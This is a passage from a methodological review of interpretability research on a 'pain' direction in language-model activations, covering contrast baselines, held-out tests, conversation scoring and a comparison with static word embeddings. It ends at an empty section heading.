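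Subtracting the controls could have produced the same results by removing bodily sensation from the direction. The subtraction did not remove all of it, since the S1 direction still promotes words such as "burning". Even so, a direction built without the bodily-sensation control would be a fairer test of how central physical pain is.

### Sadness and joy in the finished direction

The contrast set left out sadness, which is the clearest example of a related emotion that remains in the direction. Sadness has an average cosine similarity of 0.38 with S2 pain and 0.26 with S1 pain, but Ferrara reports higher values in some models, including 0.44 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.51 in Qwen2.5-7B.

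An experiment by Ferrara shows how this overlap can lead to confusion. Ferrara trained adapters (small sets of added weights) so that a model could name a direction added to its activations. The training set covered pain, fear, joy, ocean, bread and a random direction. Ferrara then added sadness, which was not in the training set. When the question used the training wording, Qwen reported pain in every trial and Llama in 80% of trials. When the question asked how the model felt, Llama reported pain in 60% of trials, and Qwen correctly named sadness in 17.5%. Pain was the closest direction to sadness in the training set. But the adapters had not been trained to answer "sadness", so the result does not show that the models cannot tell the two apart.

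The high cosine also doesn't prove that sadness has a special connection to pain. In the earlier worked example, a pool of half fear and half neutral texts gave the pain direction (1.5, 2, −1), on axes for negativity, pain alone and fear alone. Suppose we add a fourth axis for sadness alone, and sad texts average (3, 0, 0, 2). Sadness then shares as much with pain as fear does, but the pain direction's cosine is 0.46 with sadness and 0.26 with fear, because only fear was in the pool. Some of the gap between 0.38 and 0.12 in the real models probably has the same cause. The cosine between pain and sadness with a common neutral baseline would be a better guide, because sadness and fear would be treated alike.

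The overlap with joy is more surprising. Ferrara built directions for joy, anger and calm from 30 sentences each, using the pain study's neutral sentences as the baseline. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pain direction has these cosines:

| Comparison direction | Cosine with pain |
|---|---|
| Joy | 0.24 |
| Anger | 0.16 |
| Calm | 0.00 |
| Ocean, bread and music | At most 0.03 |

If the direction consisted mostly of leftover unpleasantness, anger would be far above joy, and joy would probably be negative. So the direction must share something with joy that is not unpleasant. This may be intensity, since joy and pain are both intense and calm is not. It may also be personal importance, since a humiliation and a triumph both matter to the person, while a train entering a station does not. The sentences may also share topics, because people describe opposites such as success and failure, or acceptance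 and rejection, in similar contexts.

The contrast set complicates all of these explanations. It contains angry sentences, which lower the cosine with anger, and calm sentences about blankets and sunlight, which lower the cosine with calm. So calm could share personal importance with pain and still have a cosine of zero with it. The overlap with joy is also small, about 6% of the squared length, compared with 19% for sadness in the same model. Ferrara gives the full set of these cosines only for Llama.

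*The Pain Axis* has a held-out set of sentences about intense positive experiences, which could be used to test whether the direction contains something that is not negative. If those sentences score above everyday neutral ones, it does. Comparing a roller-coaster ride with quiet news of an exam result would then help separate intensity from personal importance. The paper reports that pain scores above the positive sentences in every model, but this isn't enough to rule out the problem, because the positive sentences could still score well above neutral ones.

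### When fear lowers the pain score

The S2 direction suppresses the words "fear" and "concern", probably because the baseline contains fearful sentences. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg prefer an explanation based on vigilance. On either explanation, the negative end of the direction does not represent the absence of pain.

When Tagliabue, Dung and Berg subtracted the direction during steering, the models produced both calm or relaxed statements and concerned or alarmed ones. Using the negative end of the direction as a measure of comfort would therefore count some worried text as comfortable.

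The negative weight on fear also affects how to interpret scores on threatening text. In a test with conversations in which a user mistreats the model, threats to shut it down scored 0.70 standard deviations above each model's mean on the fear direction, but only 0.23 on the pain axis, the average of S1 and S2. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg conclude that the models appear to treat shutdown as a threat and not as present harm. But they built the pain directions by subtracting sentences about threats without harm, so a message that contained both threat and harm would lose some of its pain score regardless of how the model interpreted it. Rebuilding the directions without the fear sentences and scoring the same conversations would show how much the subtraction lowers the pain scores.

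If a detector might be used on people who are both hurt and frightened, it is safer to report the pain and fear scores side by side, along with a second pain score measured against a neutral baseline.

### Four checks on a subtracted direction

The most basic check is to rebuild the direction under several baselines. Of the four checks described here, it is the only one that *The Pain Axis* reports. The target and the related emotion should have the same baseline and the same components removed, because otherwise a low cosine may come from the difference in treatment. Including an unrelated concept, such as bread or the ocean, helps show what cosine the baseline produces on its own. If the target and the related emotion look distinct under one baseline and similar under another, researchers should report both results.

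The second check measures how much of the direction is left. If $v$ is the direction built against neutral texts and $v'$ is what remains after projecting out the related emotions, the share kept is

$$\frac{\|v'\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

On the rough figures above, 41% of the S2 pain direction remains after projecting out negative emotion, and 40% remains after also projecting out fear. A small remainder doesn't mean the subtraction failed, but quirks of the particular sentences used can more easily dominate it. To test for this, the researcher can split the target and control sentences into random halves, compute the remainder from each half and compare the two. If they point in very different directions, the remainder is mostly noise.

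For the third check, the researcher drops one control category at a time. With $m$ equally large categories, dropping category $j$ changes the direction to

$$v_{-j} = v + \frac{\mu_j - \bar{\mu}}{m-1}$$

In the pain study $m$ is 5, so dropping fear adds back a quarter of the difference between the average fear sentence and the average control. The researcher also has to recompute the principal components without the fear sentences, or the projection may remove much of what was added back. The researcher can then check whether the direction still suppresses the word "fear". Dropping the bodily-sensation control gives the same kind of test for physical pain.

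The last check is to add the closest concept that the contrast set left out, which for pain is sadness. Based on the published cosines, projecting sadness out of the S2 direction would keep about 86% of its squared length on average, and 74% in Qwen2.5-7B, so most of the direction is something other than sadness. To complete the check, the researcher can look at which words the new direction promotes and how each kind of pain scores, then repeat the procedure with the next closest concept. Shame is a good choice because the controls may have left it in the direction. If removing shame took away most of the remaining length, or if physical pain no longer scored above the controls afterward, shame would be a better name for the direction than pain.

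## Testing the direction on new text

A detector has to score text that wasn't used to build its direction, and any general claim about pain also depends on how the direction scores such text. Comparing vectors doesn't show this, so the direction has to be tested on new text. The tests range from new sentences in the original categories to documents from unrelated sources, and a good result is usually stronger evidence the less the new text resembles the original text.

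### New sentences from the old categories

The easiest test is to score new sentences from the ten core categories. *The Pain Axis* reports an AUC for pain against the controls of 0.93 to 1.00 for S2 and 0.87 to 0.98 for S1, depending on the model, but these values come from the same sentences used to build the vectors. On held-out folds, the AUC is 0.91 to 1.00 for S2, with a median of 0.98, and 0.85 to 0.94 for S1. These values are only slightly lower, so overfitting to individual sentences explains little of the separation.

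Models with 2 billion parameters did about as well as models with 72 billion. Base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, did about as well as instruction-tuned ones. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg conclude that the direction emerges during pre-training.

These results are weak evidence about any concept outside the contrast set. A held-out fear sentence closely resembles the fear sentences the researchers subtracted, so the subtraction lowers its score too. In the earlier example with a pool of half fear and half neutral texts, the average pain text scores 3.2 and the average fear text 0.9. A sad text that is just as unpleasant scores 1.7 because the pool contains no sadness, so a test against fear alone would make the direction look more specific than it is.

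A single AUC for the whole pool can also hide poor separation from one control. Because the five controls are equally large, the pooled AUC is essentially the average of the AUCs against each control. An AUC of 0.91 could mean perfect separation from four controls and an AUC of 0.55, close to chance, for the fifth. Dividing the pain sentences by category as well gives 25 pairs, such as physical pain and bodily sensation. If one pair were at chance and the other 24 were perfect, the average would still be 0.98. Reporting all 25 AUCs would show whether this happens, although each would be imprecise with 20 sentences per category.

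### Injuries that do not hurt

The held-out control sets are a harder test. The sentences in the most revealing set describe injuries but state that the person feels no pain. The researchers standardised the scores within each model so that the 200 core sentences have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On the S2 direction, pain sentences score about +0.7 to +0.9 and painless injuries about −0.4 to +0.3. In every model, painless injuries score below pain but above all the other controls.

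Injury seems to be a larger confound than the "minor" one Tagliabue, Dung and Berg describe. Half of the core sentences are about pain, and these average +0.84 across the 25 models, so the controls must average −0.84. Sentences about painless injuries then fall between about a quarter and two thirds of the way from the controls to pain.

If the scores in each group are bell-shaped and equally spread out, the AUC for pain against the core controls is roughly 0.99, close to the reported median. For pain against painless injuries, it is between about 0.76 and 0.95. At 0.76, a sentence about a painless injury would score higher than a painful sentence in about a quarter of random pairs.

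The published scores for painless injuries also average the first- and third-person versions. Third-person pain sentences average −0.07, far below the first-person ones. If switching to third person lowers the scores for painless injuries too, the first-person versions score closer to first-person pain than the published average does.

Averaging over all tokens brings the scores for painless injuries closer to those of the other controls. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg attribute this to the model having only just read the negation at the final token. Sofroniew and colleagues found a related pattern across Claude's layers. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar scores at the emotion word, but by the late layers the score for the negated version had dropped to near zero. Plotting the scores for painless injuries at each layer would therefore help test the explanation.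 If they stayed high in the late layers, unfinished processing of the negation would be a less likely cause.

Another possible explanation is that the activation at the colon partly represents the expected next word. After a painless injury the models tend to write "nothing", but "pain" is still about 50 times more probable than after an ordinary control sentence. Averaging activations over the sentence would dilute any effect of the expected next word.

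### Sadness, excitement and other people's pain

Sad sentences score below painless injuries, and so below pain, in every model. Since sadness was not in the contrast set, this result is better evidence of specificity than the results for fear and anger. It rules out that the direction simply detects low mood. But the researchers wrote the sad sentences to exclude pain and injury, so the test does not cover grief, where sadness and pain are hardest to separate.

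In every model, both S1 and S2 also separate pain from intense positive experiences and from everyday facts and activities, so intensity alone is not enough to produce a score as high as pain's.

The direction still separates pain from controls well in third-person sentences, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98, but the pain sentences score lower than they do in the first person. A detector that flagged every sentence scoring above 0 would catch most of the first-person pain sentences but miss roughly half of the third-person ones. A researcher would therefore need a separate threshold for third-person text such as stories or medical notes.

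### Conversations about harm and suffering

All the tests so far use single sentences, most of which end in "I feel:". Tagliabue, Dung and Berg next scored 420 short conversations, 20 in each of 21 categories. In 11 categories, the user directs harm at the model, such as gaslighting, insults, repeated rejection of its work or threats to shut it down. In five, the user is suffering, for instance from grief, abuse or physical pain. The other five are controls, such as casual chat and factual questions.

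They recorded activations at the last token before the model's reply and standardised the scores over all 420 conversations. The pain score is the mean of the scores on S1 and S2.

| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | User suffering | Neutral conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

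On the pain direction, harm aimed at the model scores higher than user suffering in all 25 models, and higher than neutral conversations in 23. On the other three directions, user suffering scores higher than harm, though the difference is small for negative emotion (0.06, compared with 1.03 for pain). Both kinds of unpleasant conversation score well above neutral ones on the fear and negative-emotion directions. If the pain direction represented only general unpleasantness, both should score well above neutral on it too, but user suffering scores below neutral.

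Zero on this scale is the average for a pool of conversations, more than half of which contain harm to the model. A score of −0.60 therefore means below that average, not "less than no pain", and only differences between groups are informative.

Scores also vary widely between the categories behind these averages. Gaslighting scores highest (+0.85), followed by repeated rejection (+0.72), insults (+0.64) and dismissal of the model's personhood (+0.64). Tedious tasks (+0.05) and passive aggression (+0.08) score only slightly above philosophical musings (−0.04). The researchers chose the harm categories from situations that an earlier study found models dislike, so the direction does not respond equally to everything models dislike. The highest scores go to conversations that belittle the model or cast doubt on what it knows.

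Conversations about the user's physical pain, such as a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone, score −1.43. This is the lowest score of all 21 categories, below even requests for facts. The other four suffering categories average about −0.39, almost the same as the neutral conversations, so physical pain accounts for nearly all of the difference between user suffering and neutral conversations.

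### Whose pain the direction responds to

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg take the gap between harm and suffering as evidence of self-relevance, meaning that the direction represents pain as happening "to me". They regard this as a requirement for a pain-like state. But they acknowledge that the two groups of conversations differ in content as well as in who is harmed. In the first group, the model receives hostility and pressure, while in the second, the user reports grief, crises, abuse and illness. The S2 direction promotes words such as "worthless" and "rejected", which fit the first group much better.

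Subtraction could also lower the scores for user suffering. The user's physical pain scores 1.08 below the neutral average. If the direction simply did not respond to other people's pain, a user with a kidney stone should score about as high as one who asks a factual question. The contrast set contains bodily sensations and fear, so the direction may have negative weights on both, and a conversation about a kidney stone is likely to contain both. The S2 direction also suppresses "concern", which may be present in the activations when the model is about to answer someone who needs help.

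Tagliabue, Dung and Berg say the low score is consistent with their view that physical pain is the least central kind, though they allow for other explanations. If the negative weights cause the low score instead, rebuilding the direction without the bodily-sensation and fear controls should raise it towards the neutral level. Directions built from static word embeddings, which don't represent who is speaking, also place this category near the bottom, so the low score is poor evidence of self-relevance.

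Negative weights are less likely to explain the high pain scores of the harmful conversations. Many of these conversations are also threatening, which should lower their scores, but as a group the harmful conversations score 0.78 above the neutral ones.

#### Kind words to the model

The user addresses the model as "you" in the harm conversations but says "I" in the suffering conversations. To check whether this explains the gap, the researchers wrote 60 conversations in which the user praises, validates or shows compassion to the model, in the style and length of the gaslighting ones. These conversations average −0.03 on the pain directions, and they score below the harm conversations in 24 of the 25 models.

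This shows that the word "you" does not explain the whole gap. But kind words score 0.32 above the neutral conversations, about 41% of the rise for harm. Part of the pain score may therefore come from talking about the listener at all, or from talking about the listener's worth and feelings. Kind words also score about as high on average as the two highest neutral categories, philosophical musings and creative requests, so the comparison depends partly on which neutral conversations the researchers use.

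#### Insults turned on the user

The researchers also redirected 60 of the harmful conversations while keeping most of the wording, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". They started from a revised set of conversations that could apply to anyone, whose neutral average is −0.36. The last column shows how much of each category's rise above this average remains after the change.

| Category | Aimed at the model | Aimed at the user | Share of the rise kept |
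|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and insults | +0.58 | +0.12 | 51% |
| Dismissal of personhood | +0.70 | +0.19 | 52% |
| Rude critique | +0.25 | −0.15 | 34% |

The scores fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the category. In 19 of the 60 pairs, the rewrite changed more than the target, for example by dropping a demand on the model. The drop was nearly the same in the other 41 pairs, at 0.39 compared with 0.45 for all 60. Fear scores fell by only about 0.2 and negative emotion scores by 0.10 to 0.14.

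This control is stronger than the one with kind words because it holds most of the content fixed. It shows that the target of the insult matters, as Tagliabue, Dung and Berg argue, but almost half of the original rise remains when nobody is insulting the model. They also note that users who berate themselves may seem to be suffering, which would lower the pain score for a different reason. Another useful control would be to have the user report the same insult from someone else, as in "My boss called me an idiot".

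#### The model or the next speaker

Even if the target does affect the score, that doesn't show that the direction represents the model itself. The researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke every line, and recorded activations where the user was about to reply. Harm to the user then scored +0.46 and the assistant's own suffering −0.52, nearly the same as before the swap. In another test, they gave the listener one of nine identities, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot, and harm scored between +0.57 and +0.60 for all of them.

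When Tagliabue, Dung and Berg presented each line as dialogue between two characters in a book, the gap between harm and suffering fell to 22% of its earlier size in the median model. This framing also roughly halved the spread of all the scores, but the gap shrank more. These results fit the idea that the direction represents harm to whoever speaks next. The researchers consider this reading plausible but not established, partly because they cannot tell whether the models fully adopted the assigned identities.

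Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar arrangement for emotions in Claude. They generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant had different emotions, then built separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The current-speaker vectors were very similar whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and almost perpendicular to the vectors for the other speaker. The same pattern appeared when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

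If pain works the same way, a model could represent the user's pain along a direction that this study did not measure. The low scores for user suffering would then show only that a direction built mainly for a speaker's own pain detects another person's pain poorly. Anyone trying to detect users' pain should build a separate direction from conversations in which the other speaker is in pain.

### Changing only a number

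Sofroniew and colleagues checked their emotion vectors on scenarios that include 12 user messages, each suggesting an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after 14 years. In another, the user hears someone trying to break in while their phone is almost dead. The vectors were built from third-person stories but generally activated on the matching message, so they carry over to a different format. However, one message per emotion is too few to estimate an error rate. Some of the success could also be due to vocabulary, since phrases such as "break into my apartment" are strongly associated with fear.

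The "loving" vector responded to all 12 messages, probably because the researchers read the activations just before the assistant's reply, when the model was preparing a kind answer. The pain conversations use the same position, so their scores may partly reflect the model's upcoming reply, such as reassurance for a grieving user.

The painkiller messages are better at ruling out vocabulary as the explanation, because only the number changes in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The technology news site The Decoder gives the range as 500 to 16,000 milligrams. The model has to combine the number with learned information about the drug for "afraid" to rise and "calm" to fall over that range.

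A second template separates danger from the user's feelings. The user reports feeling great after taking 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for more. Early layers show no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" score is higher for the larger one. The vector therefore responds to the danger of the situation even when the user is cheerful. The researcher has to decide whether that counts as fear or as a false alarm.

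Related emotions still overlap when only a single number is changed, so to test whether the direction is specific to fear, one would have to check that "afraid" rises more than "sad", "angry" or "guilty" does.

A similar template could test for the pain direction's main weakness, which is that it may track injury rather than felt pain. One example is "The operation took 60 minutes and the anaesthetic lasted {X} minutes. I feel:". The injury is the same whether X is 30 or 90, but the patient feels pain only when X is 30. If the score changed little between the two, the direction would be tracking the injury. If the score rose sharply once X fell below 60, the direction would be tracking something closer to felt pain, though fear would probably rise too.

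### Text from other sources

A direction that does well on held-out examples may not work elsewhere. The clearest example is the classifier for unexpressed emotions in the study of Claude. Its dialogues covered 15 emotions in five situations, and Sofroniew and colleagues held out 10% of the dialogues for testing. Chance accuracy was 6.7%.

| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
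| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

On natural documents, however, even the highest-scoring passages had very low scores and were hardly emotional. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the training dialogues. Each dialogue also came with an introduction describing the character's emotional state. If the input included it, the model could have carried that information forward through attention, and ordinary documents have no such introduction.

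The held-out dialogues came from the same process as the training dialogues. The pain study's held-out and training sentences also shared a process, so the pain direction's AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 does not rule out this kind of failure. The vectors for the 171 emotions did better on natural documents, where the highest-scoring passages clearly illustrated the right emotion. However, this check shows only that the top passages are relevant. Researchers would need to label a random sample of documents to find out how many emotional passages a vector misses.

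Existing collections of labelled text allow a more systematic test. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, built emotion vectors separately from several collections, then tested vectors from one collection on texts from another. Each test pair contains a text expressing the target emotion and a text expressing another emotion. A pair counts as correct if the target text scores higher, so accuracy estimates the AUC. The table compares vectors built from the same collection as the test texts with vectors built from the synthetic scenarios of Zou and colleagues, all in Llama-3.1-8B.

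| Test texts | Fear, same collection | Fear, synthetic scenarios | Sadness, same collection | Sadness, synthetic scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts of events | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Everyday dialogues | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Tweets | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Vectors built from synthetic text work about as well on human writing as vectors built from that writing. Both kinds give weaker results on tweets, which is probably due to the tweets or their labels rather than the switch from synthetic to human text. In early layers, vectors from different text collections have low cosine similarity, and some in Gemma-2-9B point in opposite directions. Their similarity is high only from the middle layers on, so a direction from an early layer is less likely to work on new text.

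These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report the best layer for each emotion in each collection. The figures also combine easy comparisons, such as fear with happiness, and hard ones, such as fear with anger, so the average can again be good even if the direction does poorly on the hard ones. Splitting the results by comparison emotion would show whether the errors come from related emotions.

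Results from a wider range of texts are more mixed. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, derived an emotion space from neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express emotions. The average activations for each emotion were similar to those from human-written texts, which included Reddit comments, German plays and Hindi short stories. Mean cosines were between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on the model. Yet linear classifiers identified the emotion of individual texts with only 42% to 46% accuracy on average.

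The two results are compatible because averages can point in nearly the same direction even when individual texts scatter so widely that the emotions overlap. These accuracies are also not directly comparable with those of Maheswaran and Desarkar, because identifying one emotion among several is harder than choosing between two texts. Part of the shortfall may come from the evaluation. On one collection of English and Spanish tweets, four of the five models have exactly the same accuracy, 11%, while the fifth reaches 50% or more, which suggests a problem with the labels or the classifier.

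The pain direction has been tested only on text sets that the researchers built for the study. Existing emotion datasets are of limited help. GoEmotions, for instance, has no label for pain. A first test on outside text could compare posts by people with chronic pain to posts by people whose illness causes fear or low mood but little pain. Human readers would need to label each post separately for pain, fear and sadness, since many posts will contain all three. The researcher could then compute one AUC for pain among the fearful posts and another among the sad ones, to see whether the subtraction still works on text that wasn't written for the experiment.

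## Comparison with static word embeddings

Pain sentences and control sentences differ in both words and meaning, so a direction could separate them by vocabulary alone. To measure how much of the separation comes from vocabulary, a researcher can repeat the subtraction without a language model, using static word embeddings, which don't account for context. Barenholtz ran this control on the pain sentences and on stories like those in the Claude study in the 6 October 2026 version of his paper.

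### How the control works

GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText are three widely used sets of static word vectors. Each comes from a large collection of text, and words that occur in similar company have similar vectors. To represent a sentence of $n$ words, the researcher averages their vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$. The direction $d$ is the difference in means, as before. A new sentence then has the score

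$$s = d \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d \cdot w_i)$$

With static word embeddings, a sentence's score is the average score of its words, so "The knife slices into my finger" and "My finger slices into the knife" have the same score. A given word also contributes the same amount to every sentence of the same length. If this method reproduces a result, the result doesn't require a model that combines words into a meaning.

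A failure with averaged word embeddings doesn't show that word associations lack the necessary information, because averaging throws away word order and may itself have caused the failure. Barenholtz calls his results a lower bound for this reason.

### The pain sentences

Barenholtz applied the pain study's method, including the removal of principal components, to all three sets of vectors. He ran five-fold cross-validation with 20 different splits. The last two rows of the table use a scale on which the S2 pain sentences average about +0.7 and the controls about −0.7.

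| Test | GloVe | Word2Vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, S2 pain against controls | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| AUC, S1 pain against controls | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| AUC, S2 pain against intense positive experiences | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| AUC, S2 pain against everyday statements | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Average score of painless injuries | −0.07 | −0.38 | −0.67 |
| Average score of sad sentences | −0.09 | −0.48 | −0.50 |

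The independent review, in which keyword counts scored only 0.73 and 0.67, concluded that the separation is not lexical. It covers the first version of the pain study and has not been peer reviewed. Its conclusion holds for keyword counts, but static word vectors also use vocabulary and score much higher.

Static embeddings do better than a keyword classifier because they give related words similar vectors. A keyword classifier that has learned from "slices" can't use "stabs" in a new sentence, but the static vectors for the two words are similar, so what the direction learned from one also applies to the other. This matters a lot with only 200 sentences, because many words in a held-out sentence appear nowhere else in the set.

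Language models still do better than static embeddings. On S2, the static directions put 12% to 15% of random pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2% for the median language model and 9% for the weakest. Part of this advantage comes from choosing the best of many layers, which isn't possible with static vectors.

The gap is wider for intense positive experiences. The static S2 direction separates them only weakly from pain, and the static S1 direction is close to chance at separating pain from either these experiences or everyday statements (AUC 0.44 to 0.60). A likely reason is that words with opposite meanings, such as "win" and "lose", appear in similar contexts and so have similar static vectors. Language models separate pain from both kinds of text, but *The Pain Axis* gives no AUCs for these comparisons, so the size of their advantage is unknown.

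#### Painless injuries without negation

The result for painless injuries weakens one of the pain study's main arguments that its direction represents felt pain. The static directions also place painless injuries well below pain, even though they use averaged word vectors, which don't record which word a "no" applies to and so can't capture the statement that nothing hurts.

Sentences about painless injuries lie about 45% of the way from the controls to pain in GloVe, about 2% in fastText, and roughly a quarter to two thirds in the 25 language models. FastText can't process negation, yet it places these sentences further from pain than any of the language models does. The sentences must therefore also differ from the pain sentences in vocabulary, so a low score on them is weak evidence that a model represents the absence of pain.

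A stricter version of the test would use pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, where the order determines whether anyone is in pain. For example, "The injection wore off before the operation ended" and "The operation ended before the injection wore off" have the same average word embedding, but only the first implies pain during surgery.

Sad sentences also score well below pain sentences in all three static embeddings. The words alone are enough to distinguish the two, so the low score of sad sentences in language models is weaker evidence than it seemed that the direction is specific to pain.

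#### The same change with the baseline

Barenholtz found that the pain direction's cosines with fear and negative emotion depend on the baseline in static vectors too. The cosine between pain and fear is −0.01 to 0.05 with the study's own method and 0.54 to 0.61 with a common neutral baseline. For negative emotion, it rises from 0.14–0.23 to 0.71–0.76. The language models' averages with a neutral baseline are almost the same, at 0.58 for fear and 0.77 for negative emotion.

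With the pooled controls as a common baseline, the static cosines fall to between 0.03 and 0.13. This also matches the language models, but it is less informative than the match with the neutral baseline, because subtracting the pool pushes the cosines towards zero in any set of vectors. The match with the neutral baseline shows that the overlap between pain and fear is already present in word co-occurrences, so the overlap can't show that a language model has learned how the two states are related.

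Sadness is an exception, with a cosine to the pain direction of 0.38 in the language models and only 0.10 to 0.19 in the averaged word embeddings. This is a real difference between the two, but it makes the language models' direction less specific to pain.

### Why banning the emotion word is not enough

Sofroniew and colleagues have not released the stories that Claude wrote under their ban on emotion words, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions from the replication with Qwen2.5-7B. He built a direction for each emotion from averaged word vectors and tested it on held-out topics.

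| Direction | Mean AUC | Correct emotion out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the stories | 0.84–0.88 | 41–51% |
| The vector of the emotion word alone | 0.75–0.80 | 28–33% |
| Uniform guess | 0.50 | 8.3% |

Always choosing the most frequent emotion would be right 11.2% of the time. The directions in the second row use no stories, and the emotion word is banned from the stories, yet its vector still identifies the right emotion about three times as often as chance. The vector for "desperate" reflects the words that usually appear near it, and those words remain in the stories despite the ban.

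The effect on any single word can be small. Suppose a story about fear contains on average nine words typical of frightening text, and a story about another emotion contains five. If the counts vary randomly around these averages (following a Poisson distribution), the fear story has the higher count in about 86% of random pairs, with ties counted as half. An average difference of four words per story is therefore enough to produce an AUC like those in the first row. Banning a handful of words can't prevent this, and banning all the typical words would make the stories almost impossible to write, because a writer needs some of them to convey fear.

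To check that the result wasn't peculiar to these stories, Barenholtz also tested static vectors on GoEmotions, the collection of human-written comments. They reached a mean AUC of 0.79 to 0.82 across its 27 emotions. When he removed every comment that contained one of 244 emotion words, synonyms or related forms, about a quarter of the collection, the AUC fell by only about 0.01.

A small model probably relies on stock phrases more than Claude does, which would make its stories easier to sort by vocabulary. Barenholtz gives no language-model scores for the same stories, so his results don't show how much a language model would add. But they show that sorting new stories correctly, even on new topics and without the emotion word, is not enough to distinguish a concept from its vocabulary.

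The painkiller messages in the Claude study are much better evidence. In an average of word vectors, changing 500 to 8,000 shifts the score by the same amount whether the sentence is about milligrams of a drug or grams of flour, so the score can't reflect how dangerous the dose is. Barenholtz accepts that his method can't test these messages, and thinks that they and steering are more likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

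Researchers can use static vectors to filter ordinary text. They score a large set of candidate texts with the static direction, then keep pain texts and controls whose scores have the same mean and a similar spread. If the language model's direction still separates the two groups, averaged word associations can't explain the separation. Researchers should fit the filter on other texts, since otherwise it may remove accidental differences between the groups and leave the stable ones.

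### The pain study's reply

In version 3 of *The Pain Axis*, dated 31 October 2026, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg report the same control on Word2Vec, fastText and two sizes of GloVe. Their held-out AUCs on S2 are between 0.84 and 0.88, so the two analyses agree. They reply that the two sets of sentences can be separated by topic alone. A copy of the pain axis would also need the axis's other properties, which the embeddings lack.

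| Property | Language models | GloVe, 100 dimensions | GloVe, 300 dimensions | Word2Vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of S1 pain with S2 pain | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Harm to the model minus user suffering | +1.03 | +0.06 | +0.30 | +0.16 | −0.44 |
| Highest-scoring type of conversation | Gaslighting | Loyalty pressure | Philosophical musings | Philosophical musings | Abuse of the user |
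| Rank of gaslighting among 21 types | 1 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Rank of the user's physical pain | 21 | 21 | 21 | 20 | 16 |

#### Agreement between the two sets of sentences

The S1 and S2 directions agree much more closely in language models than in static word embeddings, which suggests that language models represent something less dependent on the wording. This is a good argument, though noise may exaggerate the difference. Because S1 follows a template, a static S1 direction depends heavily on a few key words.

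Noise lowers the cosine between two directions in a predictable way:

$$\cos_{observed} \approx \cos_{true} \cdot \sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the expected cosine between two S1 directions built from separate samples of sentences, and $\rho_2$ is the same for S2. If both were 0.5 in fastText, the observed 0.30 would correspond to a true cosine of 0.60, about the same as the uncorrected value for the language models. Splitting each set in half would let one estimate $\rho$ for both embeddings and language models.

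The comparison also uses only the study's method of subtracting related emotions. In language models, S1 and S2 agree with each other far better when the baseline is neutral (0.92). The same would probably happen in the embeddings, since their pain direction also has a high cosine with negative emotion under that baseline. A fair comparison would report results under both baselines for both the language models and the embeddings.

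#### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

The gap between harm to the model and user suffering is the strongest part of the reply. Three of the embeddings reproduce 6% to 29% of it, and the gap has the opposite sign in fastText. The highest-scoring conversations also differ between embeddings. Averaged word associations therefore can't account for the gap.

The contrast between language models and static embeddings is less clear for grammatical person. When Tagliabue, Dung and Berg switched the S2 pain sentences from the first to the third person, the average score in language models fell from +0.84 to −0.07. In the static embeddings, the score rose in both versions of GloVe, hardly changed in Word2Vec and fell from +0.68 to +0.29 in fastText. They conclude that a pain sentence scores lower in language models when the pain is someone else's.

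But scores for the control sentences must fall too. If scores are as widely spread in the third person as in the first, the third-person AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 implies that the controls fall by about 0.3 to 0.8, compared with 0.9 for pain. So a sizeable part of the fall seems to come from using the third person, whether or not anyone is in pain.

An average of static word vectors might also explain why scores fell when the researchers redirected insults from the model to the user. In such an average, changing "you" to "I" has the same effect on an insult as on a compliment. The researchers could test this by redirecting their kind messages to the model in the same way, so that "You are brilliant" becomes "I am brilliant". If those scores fell as much as the insult scores, a general effect of the pronoun could explain the drop. A much smaller fall would show that the direction depends on the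 combination of insult and target, which an average of fixed word vectors cannot represent.

#### The user's physical pain

Embeddings do reproduce one feature of the ranking, the low score for the user's physical pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg checked whether an unusual vocabulary could be responsible. Excluding very common words, 55% of the words in these conversations occur in no other type of conversation, the third-highest share. Conversations about moral failure have the highest share, 62%, but rank between 6th and 12th in the embeddings. The researchers infer that a distinct vocabulary alone doesn't lower the score.

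Whether subtraction raises or lowers the static direction's score depends on what the distinctive words are. Words about arms and headaches resemble the bodily-sensation controls, which the recipe subtracts, while words about moral failure resemble the target sentences about moral injury. The comparison therefore does not show whether subtraction causes the low score. Rebuilding the static direction without the bodily-sensation sentences would be an easy way to test this.

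#### How far the reply reaches

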